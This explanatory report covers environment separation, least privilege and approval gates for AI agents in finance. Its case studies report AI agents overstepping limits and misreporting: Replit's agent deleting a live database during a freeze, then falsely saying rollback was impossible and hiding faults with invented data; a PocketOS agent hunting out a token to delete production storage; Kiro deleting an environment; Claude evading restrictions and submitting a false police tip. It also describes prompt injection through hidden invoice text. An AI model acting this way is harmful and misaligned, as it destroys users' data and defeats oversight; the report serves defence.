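# Environment separation, approval gates and least-privilege access for AI agents in finance

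## How an AI agent reaches a ledger, and what can stop it

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a database or a payment service, as well as writing text. Financial firms and the finance departments of other companies use agents to read invoices, draft ledger entries, prepare payments and change the software that handles these tasks. A firm draws up its accounts from its general ledger, the official record of its financial transactions, so a wrong entry there can end up in a tax return or a report to shareholders.

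Three controls limit what an agent can do to such records without a person's consent. Environment separation keeps the systems where people build and test software apart from the live one. Least-privilege access gives the agent only the permissions its task needs. An approval gate holds an action until an authorised party approves it. Firms developed all three for employees and ordinary programs before AI agents existed.

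### One invoice, from mailbox to bank

Suppose a supplier emails a PDF invoice for $12,400 to a firm that uses an AI agent to handle supplier invoices. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes one such agent in Business Central, the company's accounting software. The agent watches a mailbox, extracts the text and amounts from each PDF, matches the supplier against the firm's list, suggests a ledger account for each line and creates a draft invoice.

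The model first reads the document, such as an invoice from outside the firm, which might contain an instruction in white type to change the supplier's bank account. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for text in material an agent reads that the agent then follows as an instruction. At this point, only the model or a filter in front of it can block the instruction. Developers train models to ignore such text, and Microsoft tested its agent with malicious invoices but gives no success rate. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that security engineers are reluctant to rely on this kind of defence because, even if a model correctly denies access 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% of cases where it fails.

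Next the model proposes a tool call. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, stresses that the model never runs anything on its own. The model outputs a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments, and in most cases the application's own code carries out the request and returns the result. For the invoice, the request might name a tool that creates drafts and give the supplier's number, an expense account and the amount, 12,400. Nothing in the ledger has changed yet. The firm's code is therefore a natural enforcement point, a component outside the model that allows or refuses each action the agent requests. It can reject an unknown supplier, an amount over a limit, or a call to any tool the firm did not offer.

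This arrangement has gaps. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished before the firm's code receives the response. Other tools are so general that a useful check is hard to write. A rule for "create a draft invoice" can check the amount, but a mouse click contains almost no information to check, which is why Christodorescu and colleagues call policies at the level of clicks and keystrokes brittle.

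The tool then presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that the accounting system accepts as proof that the caller may act. The system can reject a credential that has expired or that an administrator has revoked. It generally cannot verify that the program presenting a valid token is the one that should have it, so it matters whose credential the agent uses. Microsoft gives its agent a separate user identity, with permission sets that an administrator assigns, and the audit trail attributes each action to that identity. An agent that uses the finance director's login has all of the director's rights, and the log records its actions under the director's name.

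After accepting the credential, the accounting system compares the request with the credential's scope, meaning the actions, records and environments it allows. Xero, an online accounting service, has recently narrowed its scopes. One older scope in Xero's developer documentation gave read and write access to bank transactions, credit notes and invoices. According to GJ, in the Apideck blog post *Xero Scopes*, it also covered payments and manual journals (entries that a user writes straight into the ledger). A program that needed only to draft the $12,400 invoice could therefore also record a payment. Apps created since 2 March 2026 must request invoices, payments, bank transactions and manual journals separately, and each of these scopes has a read-only variant. Xero's *Granular Scopes* tells developers to expect a 401 error, a standard refusal code, when an app makes a call outside its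 scopes. An agent with only the invoice scope would fail to record a payment, even if something it had read led it to try.

Older apps have until September 2027 to change over. Xero's scopes are additive, so when a user re-authorises an older app, it holds both the broad permission and the narrow ones. Re-authorising alone therefore does not improve security. Scopes of this type are also coarse because they sort requests by kind of record. In GJ's list, no scope separates an invoice for $12,400 from one for $124,000, or drafting an invoice from approving it.

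If the scope allows the request, the system stores a draft, which has no effect on the accounts. Posting makes the draft part of the official ledger, and payment sends the money. The system can hold either step until someone approves it. Microsoft says its agent never posts an invoice without human approval, and that it also needs a person's approval to create a new supplier or convert a draft into a purchase invoice. Microsoft also warns that the agent's supplier matches and account suggestions can be inaccurate, and asks users to check every draft.

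### Undoing a draft, a posting and a payment

Suppose the agent misreads the invoice as $14,200. While the entry is a draft, a clerk can correct the figure or delete the entry. Accounting systems set a point after which the clerk can no longer do this freely. Databuzz's *How do I delete an Invoice in Xero from fmAccounting Link?* explains that a Xero user can delete an invoice that is still a draft or awaiting approval, but can only void one that someone has authorised.

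After posting, nobody can edit the figure. Chow and Stefanetti (2018), in *Implementing Microsoft Dynamics 365 Business Central On-Premise*, count this among the most basic requirements of legitimate accounting software. An auditor needs to see what the books showed on a given date, including what they showed wrongly. Correction therefore means adding entries. Microsoft's *Reverse journal postings and undo receipts/shipments* sets out the procedure for Business Central: the user posts a reversing entry with the same document number and date and the opposite sign, and then makes the correct entry. For an error in a journal entry, the ledger would hold

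14,200 − 14,200 + 12,400 = 12,400,

and the mistake stays visible beside its correction. A user can reverse an entry only once, and the function covers only entries posted from a general journal, so other errors call for other correcting documents, such as credit notes. None of this reaches a report that somebody drew up between the error and the correction.

A payment is harder to undo than a posting, because a reversing entry corrects the firm's books but doesn't return the money. To recover the extra $1,800, the firm needs the supplier or a bank to cooperate, and if a fraudster supplied the account number, the whole sum may be lost. It is therefore best to stop a wrong invoice before it is posted, or at the latest before it is paid.

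### Development, test, staging and production

A production system is the live system, whose records and actions are real. Software teams usually keep several other copies of it. Programmers write code in a development environment, run it against invented data in a test environment, and rehearse its release in staging, which resembles production as closely as possible. The names and number of copies vary by firm.

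Xero recommends a separate test app for accounting integrations, which the developer can run against a "Demo Company". An agent could enter the $12,400 invoice there repeatedly without paying any supplier.

Separate environments have their own credentials, network connections and data stores. Activity in one environment should be able to change another only through a controlled route, normally a release that someone reviews. If the test system holds a production password, or if the test and production systems write to the same database, an agent that is nominally "in test" can alter live records. A sandbox is a stricter form of separation, a closed environment in which code or an agent can run without reaching live systems at all.

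Environment separation works well for an agent that writes software, because the agent can do nearly all of its work on copies. It is much less useful for the invoice agent, which has to enter real invoices in the real ledger after its trial period. From then on, the firm depends on approval gates and least-privilege access.

### Least privilege, separation of duties and maker-checker

The classic statement of least privilege is in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists it among eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. Every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder argued mainly that this limits the damage from an accident or error to what the program could reach. They added that investigators also have fewer programs to examine when someone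 misuses a privilege.

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles is that a system should refuse access by default and list what it permits. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, and a user soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through and may go unnoticed for years. For the invoice agent, this favours the rule "may create draft invoices" over "may not make payments".

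The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has turned these principles into numbered controls. In NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, control AC-6 requires least privilege for users and for "processes acting on behalf of users", which covers AI agents as written. One optional enhancement adds a periodic review of who holds which privileges. Another prevents chosen software from running with higher privileges than the person using it. Without that rule, a clerk who has no authority to make payments could ask the agent to make one. FedRAMP's *Access Control*, which sets requirements for cloud services that the US government uses, applies the rule to all software except what the provider has explicitly documented.

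NIST's control AC-5 covers separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive process so that no single party can both start and complete it. NIST's stated aim is to reduce the risk of malicious activity by anyone acting alone. AC-5 requires an organisation to identify the duties that need separating and to define system access to match. It does not specify which duties those are, so a firm could formally comply even if it chose them poorly.

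In the banks' version, called maker-checker, one party prepares a transaction and another approves it. The nearest equivalent in the catalogue is an enhancement called dual authorization, which requires two authorised individuals to approve a command before it runs. NIST suggests rotating these duties to make collusion harder, and asks organisations to weigh the risk of delay where public safety needs an immediate response.

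When an agent is the maker and an employee is the checker, a firm still has a maker-checker process, but it involves one person instead of two. Read literally, dual authorization requires two individuals, so this arrangement would not satisfy it. Replacing the employee with a second agent is weaker still if both agents run on the same model, because they may well misread an invoice in the same way or follow the same hidden instruction. Financial rules also impose legal duties concerning who must answer for such approvals.

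An approval gate enforces this division in software by refusing to carry out an action until an authorised party has approved it. For the gate to work, the agent's credential must not let the agent approve the action or switch the gate off. A prompt asking the agent to check with someone first is not an approval gate, because nothing blocks the action if the agent goes ahead without checking.

### Where, what and when

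Environment separation determines where the agent can act, least privilege determines what it can do there, and an approval gate determines when an action takes effect. The $12,400 invoice shows how these controls differ when something goes wrong.

Environment separation does not stop the invoice with the hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank account, because the agent is properly working in production. Least privilege stops the change if the agent has no write access to supplier records, and the draft goes forward with the old account number. An invoice with no hidden text, for goods that never arrived, passes every scope check because the agent has permission to create a draft from it. Only an approval gate can stop it, and only if the reviewer compares the invoice with a delivery record. If a different agent, while repairing the firm's payment software, introduces a fault that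 pays each invoice twice, separation keeps the fault among test data until someone has had a chance to find it.

### How agents differ from older automation

Firms automated invoice handling long before language models. A conventional program might read the amount from a fixed field, compare it with the purchase order and post the invoice if the amounts match. An auditor can read the code and work out what it will do in each case.

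Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no fixed program to analyse, because it composes its actions at run time. They compare it with a phone app, whose developer picks permissions from a set list and whose code an analyst can check to see whether the app needs them. An agent has only a task in ordinary language, and the task can change. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on one issue in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent should have write access to that comment box and nothing else, but nobody could have specified this before the request arrived. If the user then asks for a summary, the permissions should change again, and by then the agent may already have read untrusted text. Clearing the agent's memory of the earlier task would be safe, but it would also discard useful context.

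The problem is milder for an agent with one narrow job. A firm can fix the invoice agent's scope in advance because every invoice needs much the same actions. Scope is much harder to set for a general finance assistant that reconciles accounts in the morning and prepares payments in the afternoon, so it is tempting to give the assistant every permission it might need.

Agents also respond to a refusal differently from conventional programs, which stop or follow a branch their programmer wrote when they receive a 401 error. In the loop that Anthropic describes, the outcome of each call goes back to the model, which chooses what to do next. The agent may ask a person for help, as Microsoft's agent does when it cannot identify a supplier. It may also look for another route to the same record, such as a browser in which a clerk is still logged in or a key left in a file. Instructions alone do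 not reliably prevent an agent from using such a route. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing.

Much recent security research treats the model as an untrusted component and relies on controls outside it to block forbidden actions. Christodorescu and colleagues favour this approach but concede that checks on individual tool calls can leave gaps. To know what an agent can do to the ledger, a firm has to consider together every tool and credential the agent can reach, including those nobody meant to give it.

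## Replit, July 2025: an agent deletes a live database

Replit is a coding platform where people build and run software by describing what they want. In July 2025, its agent deleted a live database of a customer's business contacts. The database held no financial records, but a finance department that has an agent build its reporting or payment tools could easily give that agent the same power to delete live data.

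### The freeze, the deletion and the recovery

The customer was Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, an online community for people starting software companies. He was trying out "vibe coding", in which a person requests software in ordinary language and leaves the code to the model. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he spent nine days instructing the agent to build a front end for a database of contacts. The app and its database ran on Replit.

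The technology news site The Register gives the most precisely dated account, in an article listed in the AI Incident Database as *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). On 12 July Lemkin wrote enthusiastically about his prototype and how smoothly Replit took an app from testing to production. By 17 July he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of a $25 monthly plan, and did not mind. The next day he began complaining, writing that the agent had been hiding faults with invented data and reports, and had lied about a unit test, an automatic check on one piece of code.

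Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, which Fortune describes as a "code and action freeze" meant to protect live systems from any change. SFist (2025) adds that the agent had been told to show every proposed change before making it. The agent deleted the data anyway. Lemkin's post of 18 July, reprinted in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, dates the deletion to the end of 17 July, although The Register's sequence of events suggests 18 July. The lost records covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to a Cyber Express article in the AI Incident Database, *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025).

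The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore a database and that it had destroyed every earlier version. He believed this at first, but on 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked. Fortune reported that he recovered the data manually, which may only mean that he started the rollback himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback as covering database changes. According to Dhaka Stream, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company had backups and a one-click restore.

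### The agent's account of itself

In screenshots that Lemkin posted, the agent wrote that it had run commands without authorisation, panicked when its database queries came back empty, and destroyed months of work in seconds. Much of the coverage quoted this explanation, and Tom's Hardware put parts of it in the headline of *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

Other evidence supports only some of this. Lemkin found the records missing, and Masad confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database. The statement about rollback was false. "Months of work" fits poorly with a nine-day project, although the contact data may have been older. The only evidence for the panic is the agent's own text. When a user asks a language model why it did something, the model generates a plausible explanation the same way it generates any other text,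 and that explanation may not match what led to the action. Perhaps the queries did come back empty and the agent was trying to repair the database. A log of the commands and their results could show whether that happened.

A firm that investigates a bad posting should therefore reconstruct events from the ledger's audit trail and the database logs, and check the agent's account against them. A false account can also cause further harm. If Lemkin had kept believing the agent, he might have rebuilt by hand records that Replit could restore. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

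### One database, and a freeze made of words

Lemkin's development work and his live app used the same database. A Replit spokesperson told The Cyber Express that customers could separate the two before the incident, but had to set this up themselves. Replit advertises its service to people with no coding skills, who are unlikely to know they should.

Programmers often empty a test database and refill it with sample records so that each test starts from the same point. If development and production share a database, this routine step deletes real data. Lemkin later found that Replit could not guarantee that it would run a unit test without deleting a database.

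The freeze did not block the delete command because it existed only as text in the agent's conversation, alongside earlier requests, code and error messages. If the agent had been using a read-only credential, the database would have refused the command.

Enforcing a freeze on Lemkin's project would have required two controls, one that withdrew write permission from the agent's credential and one that blocked the publishing of new code. Blocking publication alone would have left the agent free to delete rows, since deleting a row changes no code. Lemkin found neither control, and on 20 July he wrote that there was no way to enforce a freeze on services like Replit. He reported that the agent broke a new freeze within seconds.

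An agent can ignore an instruction no matter how often it is repeated. Lemkin described errors that included a database of 4,000 fictional people, and said he had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to do this. Instructions are still useful because an agent that follows them wastes less time on forbidden actions. The remedies Masad announced included a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. This mode restricts the agent if Replit removes its tools for changing code and data, but it is just another instruction if Replit only tells the agent not to use them.

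### Two databases and a publishing step

Replit's main remedy was to separate the databases automatically. According to Replit's current documentation, every app has a development database, which the customer and the agent use while building, and a production database for the published app.

The app's code doesn't contain the address of either database. It reads the address from `DATABASE_URL`, an environment variable, which is a named setting that the surrounding system supplies when a program runs. This variable holds the connection details of the development database in the customer's workspace and the agent's sessions, and those of the production database in the published app. If the agent runs a command in the workspace to delete every contact, it empties the development copy. The agent does not have to remember which environment it is in, and nobody has to edit the code before release.

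The variable `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT` can also be misleading. Its value can be "production" inside the workspace because it describes Replit's own platform, not the customer's app. Replit advises customers to find out which database the live app uses by comparing the connection settings and looking for a record that the live app created recently.

The agent can also look at live data through a read replica, a regularly updated copy of the production database that the agent cannot change. This helps it work out why a live record looks wrong. The replica prevents the agent from altering live records, but it doesn't prevent disclosure. An agent that reads a replica of a payroll system still sees real salaries, and it may come across a prompt injection that an outsider has placed in a live record.

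While building, the agent may add a column or remove a table in the development database. These changes reach production when the customer publishes. Replit then works out what would have to change in the production database, flags anything that could remove data, and lets the customer try the app on a copy of production with the changes already made. It alters the live database only after the customer approves. Publishing is therefore an approval gate, but its effectiveness depends on how well the customer understands the listed changes, and many of Replit's customers chose the service because they don't write code.

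### Routes to production that remain

Replit's spokesperson told The Cyber Express that the agent cannot modify production data "under any circumstance". That may be true of direct commands, but the agent's work still reaches production whenever the customer publishes it.

The published app must be able to write to the live database, so its credential allows writing. If the agent writes a routine to delete contacts nobody has opened for a year but gets the date calculation wrong, the app will delete the wrong contacts from the live database once the customer publishes the routine. A check on the database's structure would not catch the mistake, because the structure has not changed. Only testing the routine or reviewing its code would catch it.

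Changes to a database's structure can also destroy data. Removing a column deletes everything in it. Renaming a column can do the same, because software that compares two versions of a table may treat the rename as a deleted column and a new one. Replit asks the customer to confirm a rename, and deletes the data if the customer does not.

Replit's publishing tool copies tables, columns and constraints to production, but not triggers (rules the database runs automatically when data changes) or grants (each database user's permissions). In a ledger, a developer might use a trigger to stop anyone from deleting a posted entry, and a grant to let a reporting program read but not write. Both could pass every test in development and be missing from production after release.

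Customers can also undo the separation between the agent and the production database. They can switch on editing for the database and change rows by hand, perhaps on the agent's advice. The settings page can show the database's connection string, which includes the password. Replit warns customers not to paste the string into a chat, where an agent could read it.

Replit's separation also covers only the databases that Replit provides. If a customer stores the address of an outside database among the app's credentials, the agent may be able to write to that database. The spokesperson advised developers to enforce their own permissions on outside systems. An access token with too much authority led to an incident at PocketOS in April 2026.

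Copying an app on Replit's older infrastructure also created a shared database. The copy kept the original's `DATABASE_URL`, so both apps and their published versions used the same data. Anyone who made a copy to experiment safely would have been experimenting on the original's records. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

### The same arrangement for a ledger

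In accounting, the equivalent of a development database is a test company, such as Xero's Demo Company. A firm can fill a test company with invented records or with masked ones, which are real records with names, bank details and other identifying information replaced.

Suppose a firm wants an agent to change the program that matches invoices to suppliers. The agent edits the code and runs it against the test company. The setting that selects the ledger has the same name in every environment, but the test environment holds only the test company's address and key, with no production credential in an old configuration file. When the tests pass, the agent submits the change, and a reviewer reads the code and the test results. A release system then installs the approved version, using a credential the agent does not have. Some financial rules legally require this kind of separation.

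Every system that the program contacts needs a test counterpart. A test ledger linked to the live payment service would pay an imaginary invoice with real money. Masking must also cover email addresses, or a test run may send payment notices to real suppliers.

Rollback, which recovered Lemkin's data, is a poor fallback for a ledger because it discards everything recorded after the restore point. Suppose a firm has a restore point at 9 a.m., posts 60 invoices and makes 20 payments during the morning, and loses a table to a faulty program at noon. Rolling back to 9 a.m. would recover the table but remove the 60 invoices and the records of 20 payments that the bank has already made. Staff would have to re-enter the morning's work from other records. The rollback could also erase the evidence of what went wrong, unless the firm keeps its audit trail somewhere else.

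### What tests on such data miss

Replit lists several database changes that need care. Some fail only because of existing rows, so they would succeed on an empty or tidy test database. In a ledger, for example, converting a supplier reference from text to a number fails if one old record contains "n/a". Adding a required tax code with no default value fails if the table already holds invoices. A rule that invoice numbers must be unique fails if two suppliers have each sent an invoice numbered 1001.

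Invented data tends to contain only the cases its author thought of. Masked data is less limited, but masking can remove oddities that matter. For example, if a masking program gives every supplier a new bank account number, it hides any cases where two suppliers share an account, which might indicate a duplicate record or fraud.

When a change of this sort fails, the database reports an error. A wrong result that raises no error is more worrying. A matching rule could match all 50 test suppliers correctly and then mix up two similarly named subsidiaries in a live list of 5,000. The program would post the invoices to the wrong account, and every technical check would pass.

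Replit's answer is a publish preview, a temporary, isolated copy of the production environment. It lets the customer check that existing records have survived a change and that queries have not slowed down. But a finance department's copy contains real salaries and bank details, so it needs access controls as strict as the live system's.

### Test environments with a way out

Lemkin's agent damaged its own customer's live system from a development environment. Agents under test can also act on other people's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions Anthropic had not intended on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data and on its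 own web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in incidents it had disclosed earlier, in which a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly offline test to the internet.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a case in which the model had an ordinary task, making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July 2026 it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and offered information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after it was submitted. A false ledger entry that went unnoticed between the same dates would have affected the accounts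 for the quarter ending 30 September.

The test environment needed a limit on outgoing connections. Keeping production credentials out of it would not have prevented the submission, because anyone can submit a public web form. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying in a statement that many of the tasks were ambiguous or impossible. Finance work includes tasks like these, such as reconciling an account when a bank statement is missing.

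Anthropic notified the agencies involved and is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring can stop the behaviour. It had previously done this only for some of the riskiest cybersecurity evaluations. Tests without live internet access reveal less about how a model handles real websites. A firm testing a finance agent can avoid much of this drawback by allowing connections only to named test services, such as a payment provider's test system.

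## PocketOS, April 2026: an access token with too much authority

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026, a coding agent working in the company's staging environment deleted its production database. Unlike Jason Lemkin's project on Replit, PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the agent could access a file containing a token that worked in both staging and production.

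### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a company that hosts apps and data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, used Cursor, a programming tool whose agent can run commands on a developer's computer, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it encountered a credential mismatch, meaning a key or password was not the one the system expected. Without stopping to ask, the agent searched unrelated files and found a Railway token.

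PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, the addresses at which customers reach its services. The agent used it to delete a volume, a unit of disk storage that holds a database's files. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* reprints the request, which contained the token, a delete command and the volume's ID but did not name an environment. Railway carried out the request without asking for confirmation, and the volume and its backups were gone within nine seconds.

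The agent's written rules prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them (git is a program that tracks versions of code). Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so this rule did not literally forbid it, which is the usual weakness of a list of prohibitions. Another rule prohibited guessing. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is no better evidence of the cause than the Replit agent's talk of panic.

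### The date, the outage and the recovery

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane, writing on 25 April, placed it on the previous afternoon, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives 24 April. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS had its software running again after restoring a three-month-old backup, but the backup lacked all reservations and new customers added since then. Crane spent the day helping firms rebuild their bookings from calendars, emails and records from Stripe, a payment service. Stripe was still billing some newer customers who were missing from the PocketOS database, and Crane expected it to take weeks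 to reconcile the records.

Cybersecurity News describes a 30-hour crisis. The figure comes from Crane's post, which says that 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. The old backup was already in use by then, so the complete outage was shorter than 30 hours, though the gap in the records lasted longer. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a post of 27 April, about three days after the deletion, in which Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. The article calls the recovery apparently complete. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, states that the customer has all its data back.

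### Why staging did not contain the agent

A staging environment limits an agent only if the agent's credentials do not work outside it. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it requests, checked whether the token was valid and covered the volume, and both checks passed. To Railway, the request looked like one from any script a customer might use to manage its systems.

Railway issues tokens with different levels of access. An account token can do anything its owner can do, in every workspace (a team's shared area) the owner belongs to. A workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one environment of one project. PocketOS had an account token, which gives the most access. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full authority and that none could be limited to an environment. Abdelwahab's account contradicts this, because project tokens already existed.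 Abdelwahab also conceded that Railway's token screen didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

Crane's point about actions was stronger. Railway's ordinary tokens differ in where they work, not in what they can do there. According to Railway's current documentation, *Public API*, only tokens issued through OAuth, a procedure for giving outside apps access, depend on permissions the user has approved. If PocketOS had used a project token to manage the domains of its live service, the token would not have worked in staging or in any other project, but nothing in its documented scope would have stopped it from deleting the production volume.

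Xero's scopes, by contrast, separate invoices from payments, but a scope for invoices does not by itself determine whether a token can access a test company or a real one. A finance agent's token needs limits on both the actions it can take and the company it can access, so that it can, for example, create draft invoices only in the test company.

It is unclear how an agent working in staging came to delete a production volume, and neither Crane nor Abdelwahab settles the question. The agent wrote that it had not checked whether the two environments shared a volume ID. If they did, the separation had a second gap, and even a token limited to staging might not have protected the data.

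### What Railway changed

Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of mistake. Railway's *Restore Deleted Volumes* (August 2025) announced that deleted volumes would stay recoverable for 48 hours. This applied to volumes deleted through the dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems, but not to those deleted through the API.

On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer used the API to delete a volume that held production data. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) explained that the database would not start because this volume and another were attached at the same place. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the recovery period applied only to deletions made through the dashboard.

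After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay on volume deletions to the API (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle*, 2026). It also delayed the deletion of a volume's backups, and Abdelwahab promised to review how customers choose a token's scope.

Railway has changed its token scopes less. Its documentation still lists account, workspace and project tokens, and a customer who selects "No workspace" still gets an account token. Railway now lets some customers restrict which projects each employee can open, but its *Access groups* warns that workspace tokens ignore these restrictions and that customers should treat them as equivalent to administrator access.

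Railway also wants agents to connect through its MCP server, which uses a common standard for linking AI models to tools. The user signs in through a browser and picks the projects the agent may reach, and the agent receives a short-lived token and a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, so Abdelwahab's claim that an agent cannot go rogue under this setup is too strong. The server also doesn't protect a firm that has left an old account token in a file, since an agent that finds the token can bypass the server and call the API directly.

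### Which controls would have prevented or limited the loss

A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion, because Railway would have refused the request. This is the strongest control available to PocketOS, because it does not depend on anyone noticing a problem in time. Railway's ordinary tokens had no such limit, so PocketOS would have needed to build a substitute, such as a small program that held the token and accepted only requests to add or remove a domain. The agent could then have called the program without seeing the token.

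Storing the token more securely would probably also have prevented the loss. Many firms keep credentials in a secrets manager, a service that encrypts them and releases them only to approved users and programs. This works badly if the agent runs under a developer's account, because the agent can then retrieve any credential the developer can, so the agent needs its own account. Expiry dates also help. Railway describes the PocketOS token as long-lived, and a token that had expired an hour after the last domain change would have been useless to the agent.

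Crane wants Railway to require confirmation of destructive requests that an agent cannot complete by itself. A prompt to type the volume's name would not qualify, because an agent could do that. A message to Crane's phone might have worked if it had included more than the volume's ID. Someone who knows that an agent is working in staging could easily approve the deletion of "3d2c42fb", but would be unlikely to approve the deletion of the database that customers are using. Requiring confirmation would disrupt ordinary automation. Abdelwahab points out that customers' scripts have always relied on the API to act immediately, and a script that runs at night cannot wait for someone to respond. Railway could reduce this disruption by requiring confirmation only when a volume is in use.

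PocketOS could also have placed the approval gate on its own side, in Cursor. Crane, who complains that Cursor advertises protection against destructive commands, does not say whether PocketOS had set the tool to ask before running each one. Developers often turn off such prompts to save time. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes an incident in which the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A setup mistake on a new laptop led the automation to treat the live site as safe to delete, and it erased a database containing years of course material. Amazon Web Services support staff helped Grigorev restore it. He wrote afterwards that letting the agent both make and execute the changes had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

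Delayed deletion might have cut the disruption at PocketOS from days to less than an hour, though it would not have prevented it. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, and with a delay in place could have restored the volume without Railway's help. But if an agent deletes a finance department's database at 3 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends at 3 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. The delay also applies only to deleted volumes, so it would not have helped if the agent had emptied the database's tables and left the volume in place.

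Separate backups limit a loss but don't prevent it. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so those copies offered no protection against this request. The size of the loss depends on the age of the newest copy that the agent's credential cannot delete, which for PocketOS was three months. A nightly copy with another provider, under a different credential, would have limited the loss to at most a day's records. In sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one customer reports adding another backup after reading Crane's post.

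PocketOS got its data back because Railway also keeps what Abdelwahab calls "disaster backups" at another site for events such as hardware failure. Customers cannot count on these backups. Crane waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible, and the reply to antjanlaban earlier that month offered no recovery.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

The PocketOS agent used a credential that nobody meant it to have. Four months earlier, an agent at AWS had caused an outage with permissions inherited from the engineer using it.

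The service was Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers their spending. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times report, cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees also said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which was normally required. The exact day is unknown, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) uses 15 December as an approximation.

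Amazon published a rebuttal a day or so after the report, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief, affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Reuters adds that the region was one of two in mainland China. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

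The two accounts conflict less than the rebuttal's tone suggests. Amazon's statement doesn't offer an alternative to the 13-hour figure or deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The clearest factual dispute is over a second incident, which the Financial Times attributed to AWS. Amazon called that claim entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

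Either a narrower role for Kiro or the second approval could have blocked the deletion. Secret storage would not have helped, because Kiro had no need to look for a credential. NIST's rule that software should not have higher privileges than its user would not have helped either, because Kiro had exactly the engineer's privileges, which were too broad.

Amazon has since introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack noted that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access for agents. If a colleague approves only the engineer's access, the agent can still delete an environment. Reviewing each proposed change would give the colleague a chance to stop the deletion. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objects that peer review takes up engineers' time at a company that has been laying off thousands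 of people.

### An AI failure or an access failure?

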